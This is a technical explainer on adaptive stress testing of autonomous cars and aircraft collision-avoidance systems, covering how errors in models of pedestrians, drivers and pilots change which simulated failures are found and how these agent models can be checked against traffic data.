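# How far adaptive stress testing can be trusted when the models of other agents are imperfect

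## What adaptive stress testing does and where the models of other agents enter

Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a method for finding ways an autonomous system can fail. Testers connect the system, for example a car's driving software, to a simulated world in which a search algorithm controls chance events such as a pedestrian's change of pace, a gust of wind, or an error in a sensor reading. The algorithm tries different sequences of these events, learns which ones bring the system closer to failure, and looks for the failing sequence most likely to occur. Engineers first used AST in 2015 on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision, and later applied it to automated cars and trucks.

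"Most likely" here means most likely according to a model. Before the search begins, someone has to specify how probable it is that a pedestrian speeds up or a pilot turns, and the search takes those probabilities as given. If they are wrong, the search can return an accident that hardly ever happens and miss a more likely one. How far a result can be trusted therefore depends on the models of the other road users, pilots or machines as much as on the search itself.

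### Why random simulation finds few failures

Monte Carlo simulation is a simpler way to test. The tester draws traffic situations and behaviour at random from the models, runs the simulation many times and counts the failures. This works well for systems that fail often, but if a system fails once in a million runs, it takes a million runs, on average, to see one failure. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, ran a commercial truck planner 2,000 times at random and saw no collision, while a trained AST search produced a collision in about 95% of 300 runs. A planner that collides once in every 1,000 runs would get through 2,000 random runs without a collision about 13% of the time, so the random result is weaker evidence of safety than it may look.

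Failures are hard to find partly because they are rare, but also because a failure usually needs several events in the right order and at the right moments. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of time steps, so ten options at each of 50 steps give 10^50 sequences. A guided search can measure how close each run came to a failure and concentrate on sequences similar to the near misses, which random sampling does not do.

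### Three tasks that need different answers

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three tasks in this kind of testing. All three concern a sequence of disturbances x, where a disturbance is any random quantity that the search may set. Two of them also need a model that assigns each sequence a probability density p(x). A density replaces a probability for quantities that vary continuously. A higher density means a likelier sequence, but the density is not itself a probability and can be larger than 1.

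Falsification means finding any disturbance sequence that makes the system fail. It needs no probabilities, so its results can be trivial. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the test vehicle's lane at the last moment. Such a collision is almost always possible in a simulation, and no driving software could prevent it.

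AST performs most-likely-failure analysis. It searches for the failing sequence with the highest density p(x), so that the tester sees a plausible accident before a far-fetched one.

Failure probability estimation asks how often the system will fail in total. The quantity is

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{x \text{ ends in a failure}\}\right],$$

which adds up the probability of every failing sequence. Corso and colleagues note that acceptance and certification call for this number.

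The density of the most likely failure does not determine the total probability of failure. Suppose a car can fail in one way with probability 1 in 10,000, and in 50,000 other ways with probability 1 in a million each. The car then fails in about 5% of runs, roughly 500 times as often as its most likely failure occurs. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes the most likely failure as a bound on the likelihood of failures, since every other failure is at most as likely. If the search has found the maximum, this bound holds for each failure sequence individually, but it does not limit their combined probability.

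### How the search works, step by step

The simulator contains the system under test and its environment, and time advances in short steps. At each step t, the search chooses a disturbance x_t. The disturbance changes the environment, the system under test receives new observations and acts, and the simulator enters a new state. The simulator then returns the likelihood of the disturbance, whether the new state is a failure, and how close the run has come to a failure. The run stops at a failure or at a time limit.

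The tester decides in advance which states count as failures. For a car this may be any contact with a pedestrian. In aviation the usual choice is the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Lee and colleagues write the goal, with E as the set of failure states, s_t as the state at step t and T as the last step, as

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E.$$

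The term p(x_t | s_t) is the density the model assigns to disturbance x_t in state s_t. Experts can set it by judgement or fit it to data.

To solve this problem AST uses reinforcement learning, a family of algorithms that learn by trial and error to collect the largest possible sum of rewards. The search receives the following rewards:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

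R_E is a fixed bonus and d is the miss distance, such as the closest approach of two aircraft. The miss distance matters most early in the search, when no run has yet failed, because it lets the algorithm rank a run with a miss of 200 feet above one with a miss of two miles.

Using logarithms makes the sum of rewards fit the goal. The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, and a larger number always has a larger logarithm, so the path with the largest summed log-likelihood also has the largest product of probabilities. For example, if a path's three steps have probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, their product is 0.01 and their natural logarithms add up to −4.6. A path with a probability of 0.3 at each step has a larger product, 0.027, and a larger sum, −3.6.

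An uneventful run is normally much likelier than a crash, so R_E and d together must outweigh the likelihood lost by steering the search towards a failure. Every failure earns the same bonus, whether it is a high-speed crash or a scrape, so only the log-likelihoods separate one failure from another.

To rank paths correctly, the sum must count all steps equally, which is why Lee and colleagues do not discount later rewards. Paths of different lengths are also hard to compare, because a product of 20 densities has different units from a product of 40, and changing from metres to feet could reverse their order. A tester who compares an early collision with a late one should check how the software handles this.

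Lee and colleagues also assume that, given the present state, the disturbance at one step is independent of the disturbance at the next, so the density of a whole path is a simple product. This assumption suits some kinds of sensor noise but describes people poorly, because a pedestrian who is hurrying at one step is likely to be hurrying at the next. Under an independent bell-curve model, a path with a disturbance of one standard deviation in the same direction at each of 20 steps has about 1/22,000 of the density of a path with no disturbance. If the pedestrian instead makes one decision at the start and sticks to it, the ratio is about 0.6. The formulation can accommodate persistent behaviour if the modeller includes something like the pedestrian's intention in the simulated state.

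### Two kinds of solver

Monte Carlo tree search was the original solver. It builds a tree in which each branch is a choice of disturbance, and estimates the value of each branch from the runs that pass through it. It adds an exploration bonus to branches it has rarely tried, so that it does not settle too early on a promising one. When a run reaches the edge of the tree, the solver completes it with random disturbances. It also records the best complete run so far.

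This solver can test software whose internal state is hidden. Lee and colleagues, for instance, received ACAS X from its developers as a compiled program with hidden internal memory. All randomness in a simulator comes from a random number generator, and a starting number, the seed, determines the generator's output. The search therefore chooses seeds instead of disturbances. It can return to any earlier situation by restarting the simulator and replaying the same seeds, without reading the state. This gives the search only coarse control, because it cannot specify a particular acceleration and can only keep the seeds that happened to produce a useful one.

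Deep reinforcement learning replaces the tree with a neural network. The network takes in the situation and outputs the centre of a bell curve, from which the solver draws the next disturbance. After each batch of runs, the algorithm adjusts the network to increase the reward. Early versions needed access to the simulator's state. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) removed that requirement in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* by using a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of the disturbances so far. Their network also takes the starting situation as an input, so one trained network can cover a range of starts.

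### A worked case: the pedestrian crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) uses a deliberately simple case. A car approaches a crosswalk on a two-lane neighbourhood road with no other traffic, at a target speed of 25 miles per hour. Its driving software is a modified Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the vehicle ahead at a safe distance. The modified version treats the closest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead and ignores anyone who has not yet stepped off the kerb. The researchers knew this was unsafe and wanted to see whether the search could bring out bad behaviour.

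For each pedestrian, the search sets six numbers at every step. Two are the components of the pedestrian's acceleration, and the other four are errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The search can therefore combine an awkward movement with a sensor error.

The assumed distribution for all six numbers is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred at zero, so on average the pedestrian keeps walking in the same direction at the same speed. The distribution does not depend on the car, so the pedestrian never reacts to it by looking up, hesitating at the kerb or jumping back. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic distribution could depend on the vehicle's position and the pedestrian's attention, but leave such a model to future work.

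Their score for each step is also an approximation. They set the reward to −log(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance, a multivariable version of the number of standard deviations between a disturbance and its average. For a Gaussian, the true log-likelihood falls by M²/2. The two formulas can rank the same paths in opposite order. Under the Gaussian, a path with a single disturbance of M = 10 has a penalty of 50, while a path with ten disturbances of M = 1 has a penalty of 5, so the second path is far likelier. The approximate penalties are about 2.4 and 6.9, so the search favors the first path. Koren and Kochenderfer later used −M, which gives both paths a penalty of 10. In effect, each formula replaces the stated pedestrian model with one that assigns different likelihoods to sudden movements.

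Both solvers found a collision from each of the three starting situations. In the table, a score closer to zero means a more likely path under the approximate measure.

| Starting situation | Tree search: score | Tree search: score with sensor noise set to zero | Deep reinforcement learning: score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the centre of the near lane | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the centre of the near lane | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
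| Two pedestrians, from opposite sides | −161 | −104 | −52 |

Much of the gap between the solvers comes from sensor noise. Because the tree search picks random seeds, it could not reduce the noise to exactly zero, and small errors accumulated over the run. Deep reinforcement learning still found the more likely path when the score excluded that noise.

Koren and colleagues report that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that the tree search needed. Their figures support this for the 2-metre start and for the two pedestrians. For the 4-metre start, however, deep reinforcement learning needed 800,000 steps and the tree search 1.85 million, a ratio of about 43%. The researchers also multiplied the tree-search counts by 100 to represent repeated runs.

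Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for the collision from 2 metres, in which the pedestrian turns towards the car and walks into it. The same holds for the collision with two pedestrians. They blame the car for the collision from 4 metres, in which the pedestrian does almost nothing unusual. The car fails to take account of someone approaching the crosswalk, and has very little time to respond once that person is in the road. The researchers suggest that the car's sensing should extend beyond the kerb.

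That 4-metre collision reflects both a real flaw in the car and an assumption about pedestrians. The flaw would exist under any pedestrian model. The score of −1.7 means that the accident requires almost no departure from normal behaviour, but this is true only because the normal pedestrian in this simulation walks into the path of an approaching car. A model in which most people stop at the kerb would give the same collision a much lower likelihood.

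### Three places where an agent model enters

Assumptions about other agents first affect the result through the choice of starting situation. Koren and Kochenderfer drew theirs from uniform distributions. The pedestrian's speed lay between 0 and 2 metres per second and the car's between 8.34 and 13.96, so a pedestrian standing still was as probable as one walking briskly. Aviation researchers usually have a better source, an encounter model, which is fitted to radar data and describes statistically how aircraft come close to each other. Lee and colleagues drew the starting positions and speeds of pairs of aircraft from such a model, built at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and held each start fixed while the search ran. The AST objective does not include the probability of the start, so two failures can have equal scores even if one begins in an everyday situation and the other in a very unusual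 one.

Simulations also need assumptions about how other agents react to the system under test. The pedestrian at the crossing does not react to the car at all. A collision avoidance system depends on reactions, because it works by issuing resolution advisories, which instruct the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate. In the ACAS X simulations of Lee and colleagues, pilots always comply, following the initial advisory after exactly five seconds and any later one after three. The search varies what pilots do when they are not responding to an advisory, but it cannot change the delay or the compliance. A pilot who ignores an advisory therefore has probability zero in that simulation, and the search cannot produce one.

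The third entry point is the likelihood score p(x_t | s_t), where the model of the other agents determines which failure ranks highest. The wider the assumed spread of a behaviour, the smaller the penalty for departing from the average. If the modeller doubles the standard deviation of a pedestrian's acceleration, the Gaussian penalty for a given acceleration drops to a quarter, and collisions that depend on sudden movement rise in the ranking even though the car has not changed.

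Some AST studies do not search over the behaviour of other agents. Warner and colleagues search only over errors in a truck's perception of a vehicle that cuts in. The other driver's behaviour is fixed by the scenario, so an unrealistic cut-in would affect every failure without being reflected in any likelihood score.

### Model error, search error and sampling error

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer name two limits of the method, which need different remedies: AST requires accurate models of all actors in the scenario, and it is susceptible to local convergence, in which a search settles on a good answer and misses a better one elsewhere.

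Search error occurs when the search misses the most likely failure that the model contains. In the pedestrian study, for example, tree search found less likely collisions than deep reinforcement learning did for the same pedestrian and car. Newer algorithms have not removed the problem. In the trucking study by Warner and colleagues, a sampler built on a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators, found more likely collisions than AST under the same noise model. A search that finds no failure is even harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues searched 100 aircraft encounters and found a near mid-air collision in 18. For the other 82, they could not tell whether no such collision was reachable or the algorithm had missed it. A Stanford AI Lab blog post on these methods lists as an open question how sure a tester can be that a system is safe when no failure has been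 found.

Sampling error is the uncertainty in an estimate that comes from running a finite number of simulations. It affects any estimate of the failure probability, but not the density of a single path, which the simulator can calculate directly. With random simulation, the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures seen. A relative error of about 10% therefore requires around 100 failures, which means about 100 million runs for a system that fails once in a million runs. Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of runs by simulating failures more often than they would occur and weighting the results to correct for the difference.

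Model error is the difference between a result under the agent model and the result that real behaviour would give. More computing time or a better algorithm can reduce search error and sampling error, but not model error, because every run uses the same assumptions about the other agents. A better search may even return a path that relies on a quirk of the pedestrian model that no real pedestrian shares. If the model gives a real behaviour too little probability, the failures that depend on it rank too low, and if the model gives it zero probability, the search cannot find those failures.

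## Choosing a model of the other agents

More computing cannot fix a wrong agent model, so testers have to choose the model carefully before the search starts. They can choose from five families: random perturbations of a default behaviour, statistical encounter models fitted to radar data, rule-based driver models that follow a formula, cognitive models that simulate attention and reaction time, and generative traffic models, which are neural networks trained on recorded driving.

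Random simulation only needs a model of the other agents that produces behaviour, but AST also needs the probability density of each disturbance. Control over the random seed does not provide that density.

| Family | Data it needs | Likelihood for AST | Behaviour it cannot produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random perturbations | None if an expert sets the spread, otherwise measurements | Yes, from the formula | Changes in anything the tester has not perturbed; long-lasting intentions, if the noise is independent at each step |
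| Encounter model | Radar tracks covering many flight hours | Yes, from probability tables | Encounters of a kind missing from the data, such as three aircraft at once |
| Rule-based driver | A few parameters, measurable in traffic | Not until the tester adds randomness | Late reactions; in the Intelligent Driver Model, also lane changes |
| Cognitive model | Studies of gaze, reaction times and driver errors | Yes, if the simulator reports the probability of each random draw | Errors that the modeller left out |
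| Learned traffic model | Large logs of recorded traffic | Yes for token-based models; diffusion models need extra computation | Movements outside its vocabulary; its probabilities for rare behaviour are unreliable |

### Random perturbations

The simplest model takes a default movement and adds noise to it, as in the case of the pedestrian who keeps walking unless the search changes the acceleration. Warner and colleagues add noise to a truck's estimate of where a vehicle cutting in is. The noise follows a bell curve centred at zero, with standard deviations that grow with distance:

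$$\sigma_x = 0.02x + 1, \qquad \sigma_y = 0.00625y + 0.2$$

For a vehicle 50 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, the typical error is 2 metres lengthwise and about 0.23 metres sideways.

Warner and colleagues treat the formula as an upper limit on sensor error that a safety requirement might set. They did not take these numbers from measurements because, they explain, real sensor noise is skewed, expensive to characterise and specific to the hardware. A sensor that meets the requirement would make smaller errors, so the truck should be at least as safe as in the simulation.

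This reasoning assumes that larger errors are more dangerous, which is plausible for a sensor but often wrong for people. A driver who brakes harder than usual is safer for the car in front and more dangerous for the car behind, so no single braking setting is the worst case for every test.

### How engineers build an encounter model

*Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes the Lincoln Laboratory model that Lee and colleagues later used for ACAS X. "Correlated" means the movements of the two aircraft may depend on each other, usually because air traffic control has already warned at least one pilot.

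The data came from more than 120 radar sensors across the United States between December 2007 and August 2008. They cover about 21 million flight hours by aircraft with individually assigned transponder codes and 2.9 million by aircraft using the shared code for visual flight. The engineers merged the tracks from different sensors and searched for pairs of aircraft that came close enough to count as an encounter. Their test for an encounter resembled the alert logic of TCAS, the collision avoidance system that ACAS X was designed to replace. They removed formation flights, parallel runway approaches and military exercises, where aircraft fly close together on purpose.

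They extracted quantities such as altitude, airspeed and turn rate from the remaining encounters, sorted the values into bins and counted how many fell in each. They turned the counts into probability tables, which two Bayesian networks link. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which other variables each variable's probabilities depend on.

The first network sets up the encounter by drawing an altitude layer, then a class of airspace given that layer, then the types of aircraft, and so on. The second network updates the turn rate and vertical rate of both aircraft every second, given their current values. If the model drew each quantity independently, it could generate an aircraft that climbs and turns at high rates at the same time, which Kochenderfer and colleagues give as an example of an unrealistic situation.

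The tables also supply the likelihood that AST needs. Lee and colleagues report a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ under this model for one near mid-air collision, and they treat it as an unnormalised measure of how likely the encounter is.

The model covers only two aircraft, from about 40 seconds before their closest approach to 10 seconds after it. So for tests with three aircraft, Lee and colleagues placed the aircraft at equal angles on a circle, pointed them at the centre and drew their speeds and altitudes from uniform distributions. The likelihood of those starting positions is not based on radar data.

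The model also describes normal flight without avoidance manoeuvres, so a tester has to add a separate model of how pilots respond to advisories. The two models may be inconsistent. The radar data did not show whether a pilot was following an advisory, so Kochenderfer and colleagues could not remove the effects of TCAS from their tracks. They expected little bias, partly because pilots in the United States responded to advisories relatively rarely. But the ACAS X simulations combine the same encounter model with simulated pilots who always comply.

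Another mismatch arises during the five seconds before the simulated pilot responds to an advisory, when the encounter model still steers the aircraft as if no advisory existed. The search found collisions in which the pilot first manoeuvres against the advisory and then obeys it, which Lee and colleagues say pilots do not normally do.

Engineers have since built models for other kinds of traffic. Airspace Encounter Models' *Technical Documentation* lists a 2018 version of the correlated model and separate models for flights near airports, for gliders and balloons, and for drones. The amount of data behind them varies widely. The model for air ambulance helicopters uses 758 flight hours from one provider in Massachusetts, and the documentation warns against using it for other helicopters. The documentation does not yet specify which kind of encounter model applies when an air taxi meets another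 aircraft of any kind. A tester could still run AST with a model built for other traffic and get a likelihood for every path, but those likelihoods would describe that other traffic.

### Rule-based drivers

A rule-based driver computes its next action from the traffic around it. The best-known example is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. In its simpler form, the driver's acceleration is

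$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and Δv the speed at which the gap is closing. The desired gap s* consists of a minimum distance s₀, the speed multiplied by a time gap T, and an extra margin when the driver is catching up. The parameter a is the maximum acceleration and b a comfortable braking rate. The exponent δ, which Treiber and colleagues set to 4, controls how acceleration decreases as the driver nears v₀.

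For example, take v₀ = 30 m/s, T = 1.5 s, s₀ = 2 m, a = 1 m/s² and b = 2 m/s². A driver at 20 m/s who is 40 metres behind a vehicle moving at the same speed wants a gap of 32 metres and accelerates at 0.16 m/s². If the vehicle ahead is moving at 15 m/s, the desired gap grows to 67 metres and the driver brakes at 2 m/s².

The parameters are easy to interpret and testers can measure them, but the formula gives only one acceleration for each situation. Every other acceleration has probability 0, so AST has nothing to search. The tester has to introduce randomness by adding noise to the acceleration or drawing parameters such as T from a distribution.

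The formula also contains no reaction time, and Treiber and colleagues list accident-free driving among the model's advantages. This is a drawback in a safety test, because a simulated follower never hits the car ahead through inattention. However, the model's ability to avoid collisions depends on correct information. Warner and colleagues also tried the Intelligent Driver Model as the truck's own planner, and with noisy estimates of the other vehicle's position it collided in 40.1% of random runs. A tester who wants drivers who make mistakes could therefore keep the formula and let the search disturb what the drivers perceive.

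The Intelligent Driver Model covers a single lane, so lane changes need another rule. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes several. One, MOBIL, weighs a driver's gain from changing lanes against the braking this forces on other drivers. Other rules assign a probability to the decision to change lanes, which AST could use directly.

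### Drivers with attention and reaction time

Cognitive models simulate the steps between seeing and acting. In Wang and colleagues' stochastic cognitive model, one module determines where the driver looks and for how long. Others store what the driver has noticed, assess the risk, choose an action and carry it out. A vehicle the driver has not looked at does not affect the decision, so the simulation can produce distraction and misjudgement without scripting them. A related model, DReaM, focuses on junctions.

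AST can use such a model without a formula for the density of the final trajectory, because the search can control the random draws inside the model, such as the length of a glance away from the road, and add up their log probabilities. This works only if the software exposes those probabilities. The tester also needs data on glances and reaction times, and Wang and colleagues note that nobody has shown that these models are valid in critical situations.

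Some models with a reaction time are used as a standard for judging the automated vehicle. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping uses a Japanese model of a careful and competent driver in this way. This driver starts braking 0.75 seconds after recognising a risk and brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. If a tester used this model for the surrounding traffic, the test would include none of the inattentive drivers who cause many crashes.

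### Traffic models learned from logs

Generative traffic models learn from recordings how a traffic scene is likely to continue. A model's design determines whether AST can obtain likelihoods from it.

Token-based models choose each movement from a fixed list of short movements, called tokens, and assign each token a probability at each step. AST can add the logarithms of these probabilities along a path. *SaFeR* (2026) already uses them in a similar way to generate dangerous scenarios. Given the scene so far, s, it picks the next token w for an adversarial vehicle by

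$$\arg\max_{w} \; P(\text{collision} \mid w, s)\, P(w \mid s),$$

where the second factor comes from the learned traffic model. Suppose a driver stays in lane with probability 0.6, which leads to a collision once in 1,000 cases, and drifts sideways with probability 0.05, which leads to one in ten. The products are 0.0006 and 0.005, so the formula selects the drift. *SaFeR* makes this choice one step at a time, while AST would rank complete paths, but both can use the same token probabilities.

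If a simulator draws only from the most probable tokens, the score should treat all other tokens as having probability zero, whatever probability the network gives them. A finer list of movements spreads the same probability over more tokens, so scores from simulators with different lists are not comparable. If several vehicles move at random, the score has to include all of them.

Diffusion models gradually refine random noise into trajectories, but they don't give a density for the result. Some methods can recover or approximate the density with more computation, but whether the values are accurate enough to rank rare failures remains an open question. Letting AST search over the initial noise and score the density of that noise would be easier, but it gives a different ranking because the network compresses some regions of noise into nearly identical trajectories and spreads others out.

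Some recent generators check whether a movement is plausible instead of ranking it by likelihood. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) turns a token-based traffic model into an adversary that controls a few vehicles, and accepts only physically plausible movements. *Adv-BMT* (2025) starts from a chosen collision, predicts backwards how the other vehicle got there, and uses rules to reject implausible results. These checks remove impossible movements, but they don't distinguish common movements from very rare ones.

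Even when a model provides a likelihood, it is least reliable for dangerous behaviour, because the logs contain few examples. Learned traffic models can also cause crashes themselves. On nuPlan, a benchmark of recorded driving, *AutoWorld* (2026) reports a collision rate of 8.14% for its simulated traffic, compared with 23.91% for the next-best method. Real drivers collide far less often, so a search in such a simulator might report crashes caused by defects in the traffic model as failures of the car.

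*AutoWorld* learns only by imitating recorded traffic, while some other simulators receive further training with rewards. Rewarding a simulator for avoiding collisions, for instance, would make its traffic look more sensible, but its probabilities would no longer estimate how often people behave in a given way.

### Scripted or reactive agents

A scripted agent follows a fixed path whatever the system under test does. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) define a test case this way in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, as the starting state of the tested car plus a complete sequence of states for the objects around it. Scripted tests are easy to repeat and suit questions such as whether a car stops for an object that crosses at a given moment.

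Scripted agents work badly when the tested car departs from what the script assumes. Suppose a recording contains two cars travelling 20 metres apart at 20 m/s, and the tester replaces the front car with an automated one. The automated car detects a hazard and brakes at 5 m/s². The scripted car behind keeps its speed and hits it after 2.8 seconds, although a human driver would probably have braked. Li and colleagues call it a false rejection when a vehicle fails a test that it could not have passed.

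Reactive agents avoid this artificial crash, but they can hide a real weakness in the system under test. If the car behind follows the Intelligent Driver Model, it starts braking immediately, so an automated car that brakes hard for no reason may never cause a collision. Wang and colleagues also note that a model can produce human-like trajectories and still interact poorly with the vehicles around it. An agent model for AST should therefore give a probability density over possible responses that depends on what the system under test has just done.

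### Momentary noise or lasting traits

As with the hurrying pedestrian, independent noise gives sustained behaviour far too low a probability. Suppose drivers are inattentive 5% of the time and each simulation step lasts 0.1 seconds. If the model samples attention independently at each step, the probability that a driver is inattentive for the next 20 steps is 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶. If an inattentive driver instead has a 95% chance of remaining inattentive at each step, the probability is 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 2%. Drivers are inattentive for the same share of the time in both models, but a two-second lapse is a realistic cause of a crash only in the second.

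The Lincoln Laboratory model makes behaviour persist in a similar way, by drawing the next turn rate given the present one. Traits such as aggressiveness or a habit of following closely last for a whole encounter, so a model should draw them once, at the start.

### One average agent or a mixed population

A simulation that models every driver as average can miss crashes that some real drivers would have. Suppose 90% of drivers react to a hazard in 1 second and 10% take 2.5 seconds, for an average of 1.15 seconds. If a driver must react within 1.5 seconds to avoid a crash, the simulation will contain no crashes, even though one in ten real drivers would crash.

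Treiber and colleagues used identical vehicles because they wanted a simple model that reproduces jams, and they note that a closer quantitative match would require different types of driver. Differences between drivers can matter more in safety tests. *LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests* (2025) gave simulated drivers various driving styles, and traffic with these styles exposed significantly more failures than traffic without them, whether all drivers shared a style or styles were mixed. To rank these failures by likelihood, however, the tester also needs to know how common each style is.

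If w_k is the share of drivers of type k, the density of a whole path is

$$p(x) = \sum_k w_k \prod_t p_k(x_t \mid s_t).$$

The sum stands outside the product because a driver keeps the same type for the whole path. If the modeller mixes the types at each step instead, the simulated driver may be aggressive at one moment and timid at the next. To use the formula in AST, the tester can let the search choose the type first and add log w_k to the score. For a type that makes up 10% of drivers, this lowers the score by 2.3. If the tester sets the type outside the search, the score includes no penalty for a rare driver, and failures that need such a driver rank too high.

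### Where accuracy matters most

No model can reproduce everything people do, so a tester has to choose which aspects of behaviour to model accurately. Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, propose that the more the success of an interaction depends on some aspect of human behaviour, the more accurately the model should represent it. They suggest asking how far one could simplify that aspect before the outcome changed significantly.

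The main example is car-following. A driver behind another car may not notice whether the lead driver is a person or a simple model, as long as the lead car's speed and braking stay within the usual range. How the lead driver perceives distance and controls the pedals may therefore matter little. But human drivers sometimes react late and brake very hard. If the model never does this, following it is safer than following a person, and a test based on it is too easy.

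Whether a stress test finds a collision can depend on how hard the model allows the lead car to brake. Suppose an automated car follows at 25 m/s with a gap of 25 metres, takes 0.5 seconds to respond and can brake at 6 m/s². It needs about 64.6 metres to stop. If the lead car, also travelling at 25 m/s, brakes at 6 m/s², it stops within 52.1 metres, which leaves the follower 77.1 metres, and the cars do not collide. If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops within 39.1 metres, which leaves the follower only 64.1 metres, and they collide. A stress test that limits the lead car's braking to 6 m/s² would miss this failure, however well its model reproduced ordinary driving.

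Markkula and Dogar think that for car-following it may be enough to include such extremes in the probability distribution. Merging is harder, because drivers signal their intentions, respond to each other's signals and make room according to local custom. Markkula and Dogar stress that their list of what matters in merging is only a hypothesis. They also warn that learned models do not solve this problem. A neural network can imitate traffic very well on average even if nobody knows which aspects of behaviour affect safety. Until researchers know that, they cannot tell whether the model is fit for the purpose.

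The criterion is hard to apply before an AST search because the sensitive aspects depend on weaknesses that the search is supposed to uncover. A tester who does not know that a car ignores people on the kerb has little reason to study how pedestrians behave there. One option is to work in rounds. The tester searches with a broad, rough model, identifies which disturbances the failures rely on, improves those parts of the model and searches again.

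Warner and colleagues offer a partial example of the analysis this needs. They studied 300 failures found by AST using principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. Lengthwise position errors varied widely and fell into three groups, while sideways errors followed a consistent pattern. They conclude that lengthwise errors influence the outcome more. But variation among failures is a weak guide to influence, because a disturbance that looks the same in every failure may be one that the collision requires. A tester could settle the question by removing each kind of error in turn and rerunning the failures. Markkula and Dogar recommend similar ablation experiments, which remove parts of a human model to see whether the outcome changes.

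Working in rounds cannot show how much a behaviour matters if the model leaves it out, such as pilots ignoring advisories in the ACAS X study. The first model therefore needs input from outside the simulation, such as incident reports and studies of how people interact. It should also allow more kinds of behaviour than the tester expects to need. Their probabilities can be rough at first because a later round can correct them.

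For the behaviours that decide whether a crash happens, the tester needs to know how often people do them as well as what people can do. Markkula and Dogar's criterion does not cover frequency, because it concerns only whether a change in behaviour alters the outcome of an interaction. In the braking example, the collision at 8 m/s² is the same whether lead drivers brake that hard once in a thousand trips or once in a million, but the frequency changes where AST ranks it.

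## Checking the agent model against data before the search

Recordings of real traffic can show, within limits, whether a model includes dangerous behaviour, such as very hard braking, and gives it roughly the right frequency. Testers can first compute the likelihood of held-out data under the model, then compare distributions of speeds, gaps and reaction times. Next, they can run the model in closed loop, where the simulated agents react to each other, and finally compare rates of near misses and crashes. Each check takes more data or computing than the one before, and a model can pass the early checks and fail the later ones.

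### Likelihood on held-out data

The tester sets some recordings aside before fitting the model, and then calculates the density the model gives to what people did in them. The usual score is the average log-likelihood over N time steps:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid s_t)$$

The held-out recordings should come from different trips from the training recordings, and preferably from different drivers and places. Neighbouring moments of one trip are so alike that a model trained on some of them can score well on the others by memorising.

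Because the score is an average, rare behaviour hardly affects it. Suppose drivers brake hard in one step out of 10,000, but the probability in a model is one in 100 million. The model's score is about 0.0008 lower than that of a model with the right probability. In AST, however, each such step lowers a failure's log-likelihood by an extra 9.2, which can move the failure far down the ranking.

A probability of exactly zero is easier to catch, because a single held-out example of the behavior makes the score minus infinity. Some software prevents this by replacing zeros with a small number, so testers should also look at the worst-scoring recordings one by one.

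### Distributions of speeds, gaps and reaction times

Next, the tester runs the model and compares histograms of its behaviour with histograms from real traffic. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, did this for NeuralNDE, a neural-network simulator of traffic at a roundabout. One of their measures is the Hellinger distance between a real distribution P and a simulated distribution Q:

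$$D_H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_x \left(\sqrt{P(x)} - \sqrt{Q(x)}\right)^2}$$

The Hellinger distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose 0.1% of real gaps are shorter than 5 metres, and the model never produces these most dangerous gaps but otherwise matches real traffic. The Hellinger distance would be only 0.02, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Yan and colleagues also use, would be infinite. They compare gaps below 10 metres separately as well, which keeps the many safe gaps from hiding an error among the short ones.

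A model can match the separate histograms of speed and gap and still pair the two wrongly. Suppose half of real drivers travel at 10 m/s with a 15-metre gap and the other half at 30 m/s with a 45-metre gap. If the model swaps the gaps, both histograms stay the same, but the fast drivers follow 0.5 seconds behind the car ahead instead of 1.5. Testers should also compare quantities that combine speed and distance.

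Reaction times are harder to check, because a recorded trajectory does not show when the driver noticed a hazard. The tester can measure the delay between one car braking and the car behind it braking, but a driver who saw the hazard early will seem to react almost instantly. Driving simulators allow more direct measurements, although people may behave differently in them than on the road.

### What drivers do and how they do it

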